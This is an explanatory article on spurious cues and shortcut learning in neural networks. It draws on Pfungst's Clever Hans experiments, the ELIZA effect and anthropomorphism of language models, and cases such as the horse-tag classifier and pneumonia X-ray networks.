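# Spurious cues and misleading explanations in neural network interpretability

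## What is a spurious cue, and how can one be exposed?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers until the program gives the right answers to a collection of examples, and no programmer writes the rules it follows. Neural networks recognise images, translate and write text, and answer questions, but the people who build them usually cannot explain how a network produced a given answer. Interpretability research tries to find out which features of an input an answer depends on, and which internal steps lead from those features to the answer.

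A correct answer is poor evidence of how a neural network reached it. The designers of a task have a particular property of the input in mind, the *intended feature*, such as the animal's shape in a photograph of a cow. But the photographs they collect will also show a lot of grass, which correlates with the label "cow" but isn't what the task is about. Grass is therefore a *spurious cue*, and a decision rule that relies on it is a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions become harder or merely different.

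The *Clever Hans effect*, named after a horse, occurs when a system performs correctly by relying on a cue that nobody has noticed. Most papers mention the horse only briefly, but the original investigation is worth describing in more detail because its experiments can be applied to neural networks almost unchanged.

### The horse that did fractions

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited his horse Hans every day in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping with his right forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and one half, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, told the time, and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. He also answered strangers while his owner was away, which seemed to rule out fraud. In September thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, watched closely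 and reported finding no tricks. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, although the group had not claimed that.

Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf at the University of Berlin, ran the decisive experiments in October and November. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) gives the full record. He first showed the horse cards with numbers that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that the horse's fatigue or mood could not explain the gap. When von Osten asked the questions without seeing the cards, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10. Once von Osten knew the numbers, Hans tapped both correctly.

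The arithmetic tests showed the same pattern. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer.

One series shows how easily the answer can leak into such a test. Pfungst asked on which weekday certain dates would fall, and Hans answered 4 of 14 correctly, more than the card trials would suggest. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and happened to know those four days. When Pfungst asked about dates further off, which the keeper could not work out, Hans could not answer. Pfungst concluded that the test is sound only if *nobody* present knows the answer.

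These trials established that Hans needed something from the people around him, but not what it was or how it reached him. Pfungst next put large blinders on the horse and had the questioner stand out of view, then step forward and pose the same problem again. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he did not. Pfungst separately counted another 11 trials in which he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from them cannot explain the difference.

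An earlier series with smaller blinders was much less clean but more instructive. Hans strained to see around the edges, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He was right in 72% of those doubtful trials, against 24% of the 25 in which he clearly saw nothing. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones where the horse could not see. By that count Hans answered more than half of the "blind" questions correctly, which would have suggested that sight did not matter. Blocking a cue only partly can therefore produce what looks like evidence of real ability.

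So the cue was visual, and Pfungst watched von Osten and found that it was a movement of the head. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. None of the questioners knew they were doing this. Pfungst later took the horse's role in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of movement, which was seldom as large as a millimetre.

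Observation alone could not rule out that people jerked their heads because the horse had stopped. Pfungst had two observers with stopwatches time the head and the hoof, and for two of the questioners the head clearly moved first. The timings were less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest.

Pfungst settled the question by giving the signals on purpose. When he lowered his head slightly while keeping his body upright, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. Hans then kept tapping until Pfungst straightened up, whatever the question had been. Told to tap 13, Hans tapped 20 when Pfungst stayed bent until 20. Asked to add 3 and 4, he tapped 14. Pfungst reports 26 trials of this sort with similar results. These trials disprove the claim, still in circulation, that Pfungst never used deliberate signals to draw wrong answers from the horse.

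Pfungst's procedure has three tests. Withholding the cue shows that performance depends on something other than the task. Blocking the cue's channel shows how it reaches the horse. Supplying the cue deliberately shows that it is enough on its own, provided the cue and the task call for different answers. In an ordinary exhibition, Hans would tap seven times for 3 plus 4 whether he was adding or watching the questioner's head. When Pfungst held still until the 14th tap, Hans would stop at 7 if he was adding and at 14 if he was watching the head.

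### What had looked like thought

The head movements also explained details that had impressed observers more than the right answers did. If the questioner's jerk came slightly late, when the hoof was already rising for another tap, Hans put the hoof back with a visible hitch, as though unsure of his result. If the jerk came later still, with the hoof on its way down, he pulled it back just before it touched the ground, and spectators thought he had caught a mistake at the last moment. An even later jerk produced one tap too many. Pfungst could tell from these variations that Hans never knew in advance which tap would be the last. Hans also tapped faster when the answer was a large number, as if to finish a tedious job, because questioners expecting a large number bent lower and his speed varied with the angle of their bodies.

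Hans was sometimes right when the questioner was wrong. Count zu Castell, one of the regular questioners, entered the stall on 8 September believing it was the 7th. He asked the date, and Hans tapped eight times. Stories like this did more than anything else for the horse's reputation, but Pfungst found only seven on record. He attributed four to lapses of concentration that delayed the questioner's signal by a tap or two, and judged the other three too poorly documented to explain. This is the weakest part of his case, because it relies on his memory of his own state of mind. But seven anecdotes count for little compared with the trials in which nobody knew the answer.

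Pfungst gave a persuasive account of how the horse came to watch for millimetre movements while his owner was trying to teach him numbers, though he had to reconstruct it because nobody had recorded the early lessons. Von Osten set out wooden pins, said the number aloud, and gave the horse bread or carrots when he stopped at the right tap. The pins changed from lesson to lesson and the words meant nothing to the horse, but before every reward von Osten, who had bent over to count, straightened up. He believed he was rewarding arithmetic, but he was actually rewarding the horse for stopping at the right moment, and his own movement was the easiest guide to that moment.

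Pfungst's experiments explained Hans's performance and showed that the horse could neither count nor read. But Hans was a domesticated animal kept alone in a yard, and Pfungst warned against generalising from him to what animals can do. He also warned against returning to the old view of animals as machines.

### Networks, training and explanations

The same thing happens in a network, which works roughly as follows. The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one or more for each point. It consists of many small units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own *weights*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's *activation* for that picture, and it becomes an input to units in the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer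 with the highest score.

The weights start out random. Training runs labelled examples through the network and computes a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs fall short of the labels. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with further examples, often millions of times. The loss plays the role that carrots did in the courtyard. In ordinary training of this kind, it only compares outputs with labels and has no term for whether the network relies on the animal or the grass.

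A *mechanistic explanation* describes what the internal parts of a trained network compute and how those parts combine to produce the output. Other explanations only mark the parts of the input that mattered. An explanation of either kind is *faithful* if it matches what the network computes, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. It can have one of these properties without the other.

An explanation can be appealing and have experimental support, yet describe something that does not happen. Von Osten's explanation of Hans is an example. He believed the horse's hearing was so sharp that he could hear a question spoken only inwardly. In 20 trials, von Osten blocked the supposed sound, for instance by closing his own nose and mouth or covering the horse's ears, and 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 trials he left the sound unblocked, and every answer was right. Both results matched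 his theory. But when Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans answered correctly even when he supposedly could not hear, and did just as well when Pfungst did not put the question inwardly at all. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's own expectations had produced the earlier results.

The tools researchers use to study networks carry the same risk. According to the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026), one cause of the effect is that explanation methods often give plausible but misleading accounts of which inputs mattered.

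### How training produces a shortcut

The smallest example of the mechanism has two features and a single unit. Suppose each example has a label, +1 or −1, equally often. The intended feature also takes the value +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 80% of the time, while the cue agrees with it 95% of the time. Given the label, the two are independent, so knowing that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. A thousand examples then divide as follows.

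| Intended feature | Cue | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| agrees with label | agrees with label | 760 |
| disagrees | agrees | 190 |
| agrees | disagrees | 40 |
| disagrees | disagrees | 10 |

The unit computes a score, w₁ × (intended feature) + w₂ × (cue), and converts it into the probability that the label is +1 as 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability that the unit gives to the correct label. With this loss, each example pushes each weight in proportion to the unit's error on that example times the value of that weight's feature.

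Both weights start at zero, so the unit gives every label a probability of one half and all errors are the same size. The first update to each weight therefore depends only on how many more times its feature agrees with the label than disagrees. That difference is 800 − 200 = 600 for the intended feature and 950 − 50 = 900 for the cue, so the cue's weight grows 1.5 times as fast from the first step.

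Training settles where the pushes cancel. For features that are independent given the label, this happens when each weight equals the logarithm of the odds that its feature is right:

- w₁ = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39
- w₂ = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

When the features agree, their contributions add up and the unit is very confident. When they conflict, the answer follows the cue because its contribution of 2.94 outweighs the intended feature's 1.39. The features have no other values, so the intended feature changes the unit's confidence but never its answer.

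When the two features conflict, the unit follows the cue, which is right in 190 of the 230 conflicting examples, while the intended feature is right in the other 40. No rule that uses the two features can do better on these data, so this isn't a failure of training. Relying on the cue becomes a problem when the unit is applied to examples from another source.

| How often the cue agrees with the label | Accuracy of the trained unit | Accuracy of the intended feature alone |
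|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 95% | 80% |
| 50%, uninformative | 50% | 80% |
| 5%, reversed | 5% | 80% |

A unit that had learned nothing would score 50%. To score 5%, as in the last row, a unit must be following a reliable rule that gives the wrong answer in that test, much as Hans reliably tapped 14 for 3 plus 4.

Pfungst's tests also work on this unit. Shuffling the cue's values among the examples withholds the cue, since the values are no longer related to the labels, and accuracy falls to 50%. Setting the cue to +1 or −1 by hand determines the unit's answer every time. Fixing the cue's input at zero blocks the channel and leaves a score of 1.39 times the intended feature, which gives 80% accuracy. Unlike Hans in his blinders, the unit can still use the intended feature. Accuracy was lower with the shuffled cue because the cue still determined the unit's answers.

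So a network can rely on a shortcut for every answer it gives and still have learned the intended feature. This also happens outside toy examples. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites earlier work in which researchers took networks trained on data with spurious cues and recovered the core features by retraining only the last layer on data from the setting where the network was to be used. In the example above, retraining on data where the cue is uninformative would reduce the cue's weight to zero and leave the intended feature's weight at 1.39. Someone who saw only the 50% score might wrongly conclude that the unit had learned nothing about the intended feature.

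### Why a held-out test misses it

Researchers normally set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the network's accuracy on that part. This *held-out test* can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it has learned a shortcut, because a random split leaves the cue about as common in one part as in the other.

In the two-feature example, the held-out accuracy will be 95%, give or take sampling error. A test set of ten thousand examples would make this estimate accurate to about half a percentage point, but it still wouldn't show whether the unit relies on the shortcut. Held-out accuracy can even lead a researcher to choose the shortcut. If the researcher compares the trained unit with one that uses only the intended feature, the trained unit will be kept because it scores 95% against 80%.

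Geirhos and colleagues built a case in which the score cannot distinguish between the candidate rules. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work on new pictures from the same source. When the experimenters put the shapes in other places, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had relied on position. The experimenters wanted it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that.

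The recommended remedy is to test the model on data that differ systematically from the training data, called *out-of-distribution* data. Varying position exposes a rule based on position, and varying size exposes one that counts pixels. Each test exposes only the shortcuts that depend on what it varies, so a test that varied only size would have missed the position rule.

A held-out set does contain some evidence of the problem. The cue will disagree with the label in about 50 of a thousand test examples, and the trained unit gets all of those wrong. Averaging over all the examples hides this pattern. Breaking the results down by cue would reveal it, but only someone who already suspected the cue and had recorded it for each example could do that. If the cue always agrees with the label, as position did for the stars and moons, there are no such examples to find.

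In practice, examples without the cue are often too scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting image classifiers under deliberately harsh conditions, with little data and a very strong spurious cue that was also present in the data used to choose between models. With so few examples lacking the cue, choosing between models was unreliable, even for methods designed to remove shortcuts. They also note that several research communities work on this problem under different names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, and mostly cite their own members.

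### Which cues a network picks up

In the two-feature example, training favoured the more predictive feature. Real features also differ in how hard they are to compute. An object's colour is available almost directly from the pixels, while its shape takes many steps to extract. Training tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, or instead of them, and this tendency is called *simplicity bias*. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a preference for the easier cue when several would each allow perfect accuracy, and gives colour as its example.

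The preference for simple features can be extreme. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data in which simple and complex features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks relied only on the simplest feature, and scrambling the others did not affect their predictions. The result held across several types of network.

The arithmetic above shows part of the reason. Training adjusts the weights in response to errors. If the cue in the two-feature example always agreed with the label, its growing weight would shrink all the errors towards zero, and the other weight would stall at about 0.7 while the cue's kept rising. A feature that is learned early and fits every example leaves little error for later features to correct. Geirhos and colleagues say that the standard loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have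 found a simple predictor.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a "feature". Demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias have therefore relied on partly artificial data, such as coloured digits, where the experimenter put the features in and knows what they are. How simple a feature is also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues' fully connected network, which has separate weights for every point of the image, could easily use position to tell the stars from the moons. They say a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have done so.

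What happens when simplicity and predictive power pull in different directions? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network behaves roughly like someone trying to write down the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule has two parts: the bits needed to describe the rule itself, and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. The first is paid once. The second grows with every example:

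total cost = cost of the rule + (number of examples) × (cost per example)

When there are few examples, the simpler rule wins even if it predicts badly, but the more predictive rule overtakes it once there are enough, even if it is complicated. In the two-feature example, a rule based on the intended feature alone needs about 0.72 bits per example, and one based on the cue alone needs about 0.29. If the cue were harder to extract than the intended feature, and its rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, the cue's rule would give a shorter total description only after around 2,300 examples.

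More data can therefore help or hurt, depending on which feature is more complicated. Marty and colleagues tested both cases by training networks to sort handwritten digits into those below and above 5. In one version, the spurious cue was the digit's colour, which was easy to learn but less predictive than its shape. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and switched to shape when trained on more. In the other version, the cue was a small watermark at the edge of the image, which was highly predictive but drawn from a bank of patterns that the network would have to memorise. Reliance on shape peaked at medium amounts of data, and with more data networks switched to the watermark. To measure what a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy, a variant of Pfungst's withholding test. Across their settings,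 the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The theory assumes that features separate cleanly, which they seldom do in real photographs, and it predicts an abrupt switch from one feature to the other, whereas the networks switched gradually. Still, it explains an otherwise surprising finding cited in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), that larger models rely more on a spurious cue when it carries more signal than the intended feature. The theory also gives a reason to doubt the most common remedy, collecting more data. If the extra examples come from the same source, they contain the same cue, and a network that previously had too few examples to learn a complicated cue may now have enough.

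## Why do people see human-like reasoning in a model's output?

When the questioner moved his head late, spectators thought Hans was catching his own mistakes. Sixty years later, people made a similar error about sentences typed by ELIZA, a program that held conversations through a typewriter. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the program and published its rules in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), hoping that readers would think less of it once they understood how it worked.

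### A conversation made from a list

ELIZA took its rules from a separate script. In the best-known script, the program imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements back into questions. The script lists keywords and ranks some above others. Each keyword has templates that cut a sentence into pieces, and each template has a few stock phrases to combine with those pieces.

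In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user typed "My mother takes care of me". The program first swapped the pronouns, which gave "your mother takes care of you". The keyword was "my", and its first template fits any sentence in which a family word such as "mother" follows "your". The program then put the stock phrase "Who else in your family" in front of the words after "mother" and printed "Who else in your family takes care of you".

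This template has four stock phrases, and the program used the next one each time the template fitted. It asked to hear more about the family, then asked who else in the family did something, then repeated the relative's name, and finally asked what else came to mind about that person. In the published conversation, it gave these replies in this order to four remarks about the user's mother and father. The replies read as if a therapist were getting closer to the point, even though their order was fixed in advance.

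The last reply in the conversation looks the most insightful, but it came from a fallback rule. The user typed only "Bullies", and the program asked whether that had anything to do with the user's boyfriend making them come there, which the user had mentioned near the start. "Bullies" contains no keyword, and in such cases the program printed either an empty remark like "Please go on" or an earlier sentence that it had stored for the purpose.

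Weizenbaum chose a therapist because therapists can appear to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies that reason, along with the knowledge and reasoning ability that seem to lie behind it. He also thought the illusion could survive much contrary evidence. A user who gets an odd reply may think up a clever motive for it, which makes the program seem more intelligent than before. The user gives up only when these excuses become too elaborate or contradict each other.

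Weizenbaum wrote that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no numbers. He proposed experiments on how long the belief would last and how instructions would affect it. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, reports that Weizenbaum never used the program for such research but argues that this was its purpose. If so, people who remember ELIZA as the first chatbot have misunderstood it. Researchers now use the term *ELIZA effect* for the tendency to read more understanding into a program than its workings justify.

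### When people anthropomorphise, and when they are right to

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human mental states or reasoning to something that is not human. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors to explain why people do it more in some situations than in others.

The first factor is available knowledge about humans. People know themselves better than anything else, and they use that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. The theory therefore predicts more anthropomorphism towards things that look or move like people, and more in young children, who have had little time to learn how other things work. The second factor is the wish to explain and predict, which should matter most when something behaves unpredictably. The third is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more prone to anthropomorphism.

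Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* and found support for the first and third factors. For instance, lonely people ascribed more human qualities to pets and gadgets, and people whom experimenters had made to feel lonely described their pets as more human-like. No study had directly tested the second factor. In the closest one, people rated an unpredictable dog as more human-like than a predictable one, but the dogs might have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. Waytz and colleagues therefore varied apparent unpredictability itself in four studies, and in a fifth they gave people an incentive to predict correctly. Greater unpredictability and the incentive both increased anthropomorphism.

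In their sixth study, the one most relevant to interpretability, anthropomorphising a thing made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. If attributing human traits to a thing itself makes people feel they understand it, that feeling is poor evidence that the thing has those traits.

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon put less weight on what people believe. They found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the computers are machines. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, counts this result among the forerunners of today's reactions to chatbots. If Nass and Moon are right, human-like cues will trigger social behaviour, and reminding people that they are dealing with a machine will not reliably stop it. A user may thank a chatbot but, if asked, deny that it has feelings, so politeness towards a program is weak evidence that the user believes it has a mind.

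*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising ...* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text-based chatbots. On average, human-like cues had a small positive effect on people's social responses, including trust and rapport, and the size of the effect depended on the kind of cue and the task.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account also covers when people are right to use mental terms. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do: from its physical make-up (the physical stance), from what it is for (the design stance), or from the beliefs and goals it would be rational for it to act on (the *intentional stance*). Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give his example of a chess program. Someone who says that the program "wants" to protect its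 queen can often predict the next move, while working it out from the circuits would be hopeless. In Dennett's view, the success of such predictions justifies the stance. Freire and colleagues stress that taking the intentional stance does not commit anyone to a claim about the program's inner nature.

Hans shows how demanding this standard has to be, since "he is adding" predicted his taps well until Pfungst took control of the cue.

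### Why language is such a strong trigger

People see intentions even in moving shapes. When Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animation of triangles and circles, the viewers described pursuit, conflict and escape. But language has a special standing as evidence of thought. According to Freire and colleagues, Descartes held that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances. Until recently this rule worked well in practice, because almost nothing except people could use words that way.

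Capraro suggests that people use a heuristic, treating fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind. This resembles a shortcut that a neural network learns from its training examples, since every fluent speaker anyone had met also had a mind. Language models are the first widespread exception, and they produce fluent, responsive language in great quantity.

People see human-like reasoning partly because a model trained on human writing produces phrases like "I think" and "I understand", which people normally use to report a mental state. The grammar people use to describe models also contributes. Freire and colleagues note that "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program in the grammatical position of a speaker who means something.

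Capraro also uses a distinction from earlier work, between formal and functional linguistic competence, that helps to separate fluency from what people infer from it. *Formal* competence is the ability to produce grammatical and coherent text. *Functional* competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and a grasp of the situation. Fluency is direct evidence of formal competence only, though a model may also have a great deal of functional competence.

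The sense of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a present-day language model. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever treat this as an important difference. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might just make the ELIZA effect stronger. We would expect a lasting impression on either view, so it can't settle which is right.

### Experiments on language models

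Many users are willing to attribute some degree of consciousness to language models, and heavier users do so more, according to survey research that Freire and colleagues cite. Specialists have been far more sceptical. In a 2020 survey, about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 25% chance that they would exist by 2034.

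The link with frequent use has at least two explanations. Use may encourage the belief, or people who already hold it may enjoy using the models more. An experiment can separate cause from effect. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran one on how descriptions of language models affect beliefs about them, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, based on Dennett's three stances. The fourth group watched no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

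| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering or reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two kinds of rating by about half a point each and did not change the third. The differences between the rows are much larger than the effect of the video. Participants in every group readily credited language models with memory and reasoning, but almost nobody credited them with bodily states, so people were not treating the models as human in every respect.

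The difference remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities that the video had mentioned, which suggests that the companion group was not simply repeating what the video had told them. It appeared again in a second sample nine months later. Both experiments measured beliefs within minutes of a single video, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

Although the companion group ascribed the most mental capacity to the models, it reported less trust in their outputs than the tool group did (4.31 versus 4.77). People who had watched any of the three videos were also more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none, even though the videos described language models in conflicting ways.

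The second experiment, with 604 people, tested whether these beliefs affect behaviour. Before answering each of eight difficult two-choice factual questions, participants read a fictitious model's answer and an explanation of about 100 words. Chen and colleagues made half of the answers wrong and half of the explanations self-contradictory, and used all four combinations.

Participants adopted the model's answer 85% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 62% of the time when it contradicted itself. Whether the answer was correct made no reliable difference. They adopted 71% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so they got slightly fewer than half of the questions right, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. Consistent explanations were more persuasive even though the experiment was designed so that consistency was unrelated to accuracy.

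The researchers chose questions that few people could answer, so the result applies to readers who cannot check what they are told. People who consult a language model are often in this position, as are most people who read an account of what goes on inside one.

The videos had almost no effect on overall reliance, which was between 74% and 77% in every group, but people who had seen the machine video adopted fewer of the answers with self-contradictory explanations (57%). Descriptions of a model thus changed people's stated views of its mind more easily than their use of its answers. Among those who had seen the companion video, people who answered the questions before rating the models gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated first. This runs against the survey finding that heavier users ascribe more of a mind to models, and suggests that the survey result may partly reflect who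 chooses to use them.

### Should researchers drop mental vocabulary?

Some researchers want to stop using words like "knows" and "understands" for language models. Mariel Goddu and colleagues make the strongest statement of this view among those Freire and colleagues collect. They were responding to a proposal that models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions. They answered that language models don't know anything in the human sense, and called it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit them with even part of human knowledge. Their practical reason is that saying a model "knows" something leads people to misjudge where it will fail. Someone who knows that a bridge is closed won't send a driver across it, and a user may expect the same of a model that has printed "the bridge is closed".

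A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller supports this position. In it, a very clever octopus listens to the messages that two stranded people exchange, learns to predict them, and eventually takes the place of one of them. The octopus can chat, but it fails when a good answer depends on objects it has never seen. Bender and Koller conclude that exposure to the form of language does not by itself give access to meaning.

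The argument works if meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate about the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have applied a rival theory to language models, in which a concept's meaning lies in its role in inference. Grasping "dog", for example, is partly being able to infer "animal". If that theory is right, a system trained only on text could have at least some meaning. Freire and colleagues doubt that the theory fits language models. More conversations with a model won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about the theory of meaning.

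Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest describing a model's dialogue as role-play. People can then say that the character believes a shop is open, much as they say that Hamlet suspects his uncle, without attributing the belief to the model. This lets them keep using mental terms, which are often the shortest way to describe a long stretch of behaviour. But they may forget that the belief belongs to the character, and even experts slip into wording that assumes the model understands, which is the point in dispute.

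People can deny that a machine is intelligent as automatically as they assume that it is. In a 1962 article that Shrager reprints in part, Weizenbaum reported the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's observation that people call a machine's behaviour intelligent as long as they can't see how it works. Once they understand it, they feel slightly cheated and call it "merely mechanical". This tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it is now known as the *AI effect*. Weizenbaum concluded sardonically that one could measure an AI programmer's success by the share of observers fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled.

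An explanation of a system counts against an ability when it reveals that something the ability requires is missing. ELIZA's rules, for example, discard almost everything the user types, so the program cannot be following the conversation. The AI effect makes every explanation count against the system, whatever the explanation contains. By that reasoning, a complete account of the human brain would show that people don't think. "It only predicts the next word" doesn't show that a model lacks anything reasoning requires, because it describes the task the model was trained on and leaves open what the network computes to do it.

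### What would justify saying that a model reasons

Weizenbaum wrote that the test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. A program can keep a conversation going without doing this. If a user says he is not married and later mentions his wife, a listener who understood would infer that he is probably widowed or divorced, or else confused. ELIZA could reply grammatically to either sentence but could not connect them.

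Pfungst's experiments add a second requirement, that the conclusion must differ from the one a shortcut would give. Solving a famous puzzle is weak evidence of reasoning, because the solution may have appeared in the model's training data. Solving a changed version with a different correct answer is stronger evidence, and solving several such versions is stronger still. The steps a model writes before its answer are also output, so they need the same testing.

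Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, for example, tested whether language models can work out what an opponent is thinking. Earlier researchers had mostly tested this ability with short stories, but this study used repeated games. In one, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while a computer-run employer chooses whether to inspect. Writing fluently does not help a model here, because the only data are choices and payoffs.

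They then fitted several mathematical descriptions of a player to the choices. The simplest player learns only which of its own actions have succeeded. A more sophisticated one also tracks what the opponent tends to do. The most sophisticated anticipates how its own choices will change the opponent's. This last description fitted human choices best. In a version of rock-paper-scissors that used arbitrary letters for the moves, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to opponents of different sophistication and did better than the human players.

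When the researchers prompted models to predict the employer's move before choosing, all three models they tested this way earned more. From the payoffs alone, a reader would have concluded that all three predicted the employer accurately, but only GPT-4.1 did better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, yet its average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1. Gemini's were worse than chance, and its payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Accurate prediction of the employer's moves can't explain those two gains.

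A model's choices can support the claim that it behaves like a player who reasons about its opponent, but claims about its internal process need evidence from inside the model. Freire and colleagues cite a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team found that the network's activations encoded the state of the board, and that altering this encoding changed its predictions. This supports the claim that the network tracks the board and uses that information to predict moves. Accepting that claim doesn't require deciding whether the network has a mind.

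## Which image and medical systems were right for the wrong reason?

An image classifier can label horses correctly without picking out the horse, though people who see only its labels tend to assume that it has. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined a classifier that did well on photographs of horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its data had the same copyright tag in a bottom corner. The researchers computed *heatmaps*, pictures that mark the parts of an input said to have influenced the output, and these marked the tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it labelled a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's photograph.

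Someone looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand may never reach the odd ones, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group similar heatmaps into clusters. Each cluster suggests one way the classifier reaches its answers. If the heatmaps in a cluster all mark the same corner, the researcher can look there, even if nobody suspected a tag. Heatmaps are not always reliable, so the pasted tag is better evidence than the clusters.

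An even better-known classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues built it in 2016, choosing the training photographs so that the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They wanted a bad classifier to test whether students would trust it less once they saw which parts of the pictures it used, and fewer students trusted it afterward. Delzer and Bender list it beside the horse tag as a popular example of a spurious correlation, and many retellings make it sound like an accident. The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can expose a shortcut, but it doesn't show how often shortcuts arise by themselves.

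Hospital X-rays provided a case that researchers had not set up deliberately. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on images from two of the institutions reached 0.931 on new images from those two, but only 0.815 on images from the third.

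The likely cue was the hospital. About 34% of the X-rays from one of the two institutions showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Ranking the images by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the institution was right more than 99.9% of the time, so the cue was easy to extract. These figures don't establish how much the pneumonia network relied on it. Its AUC of 0.815 at an unfamiliar hospital was also much better than guessing, so it had probably learned something about pneumonia too.

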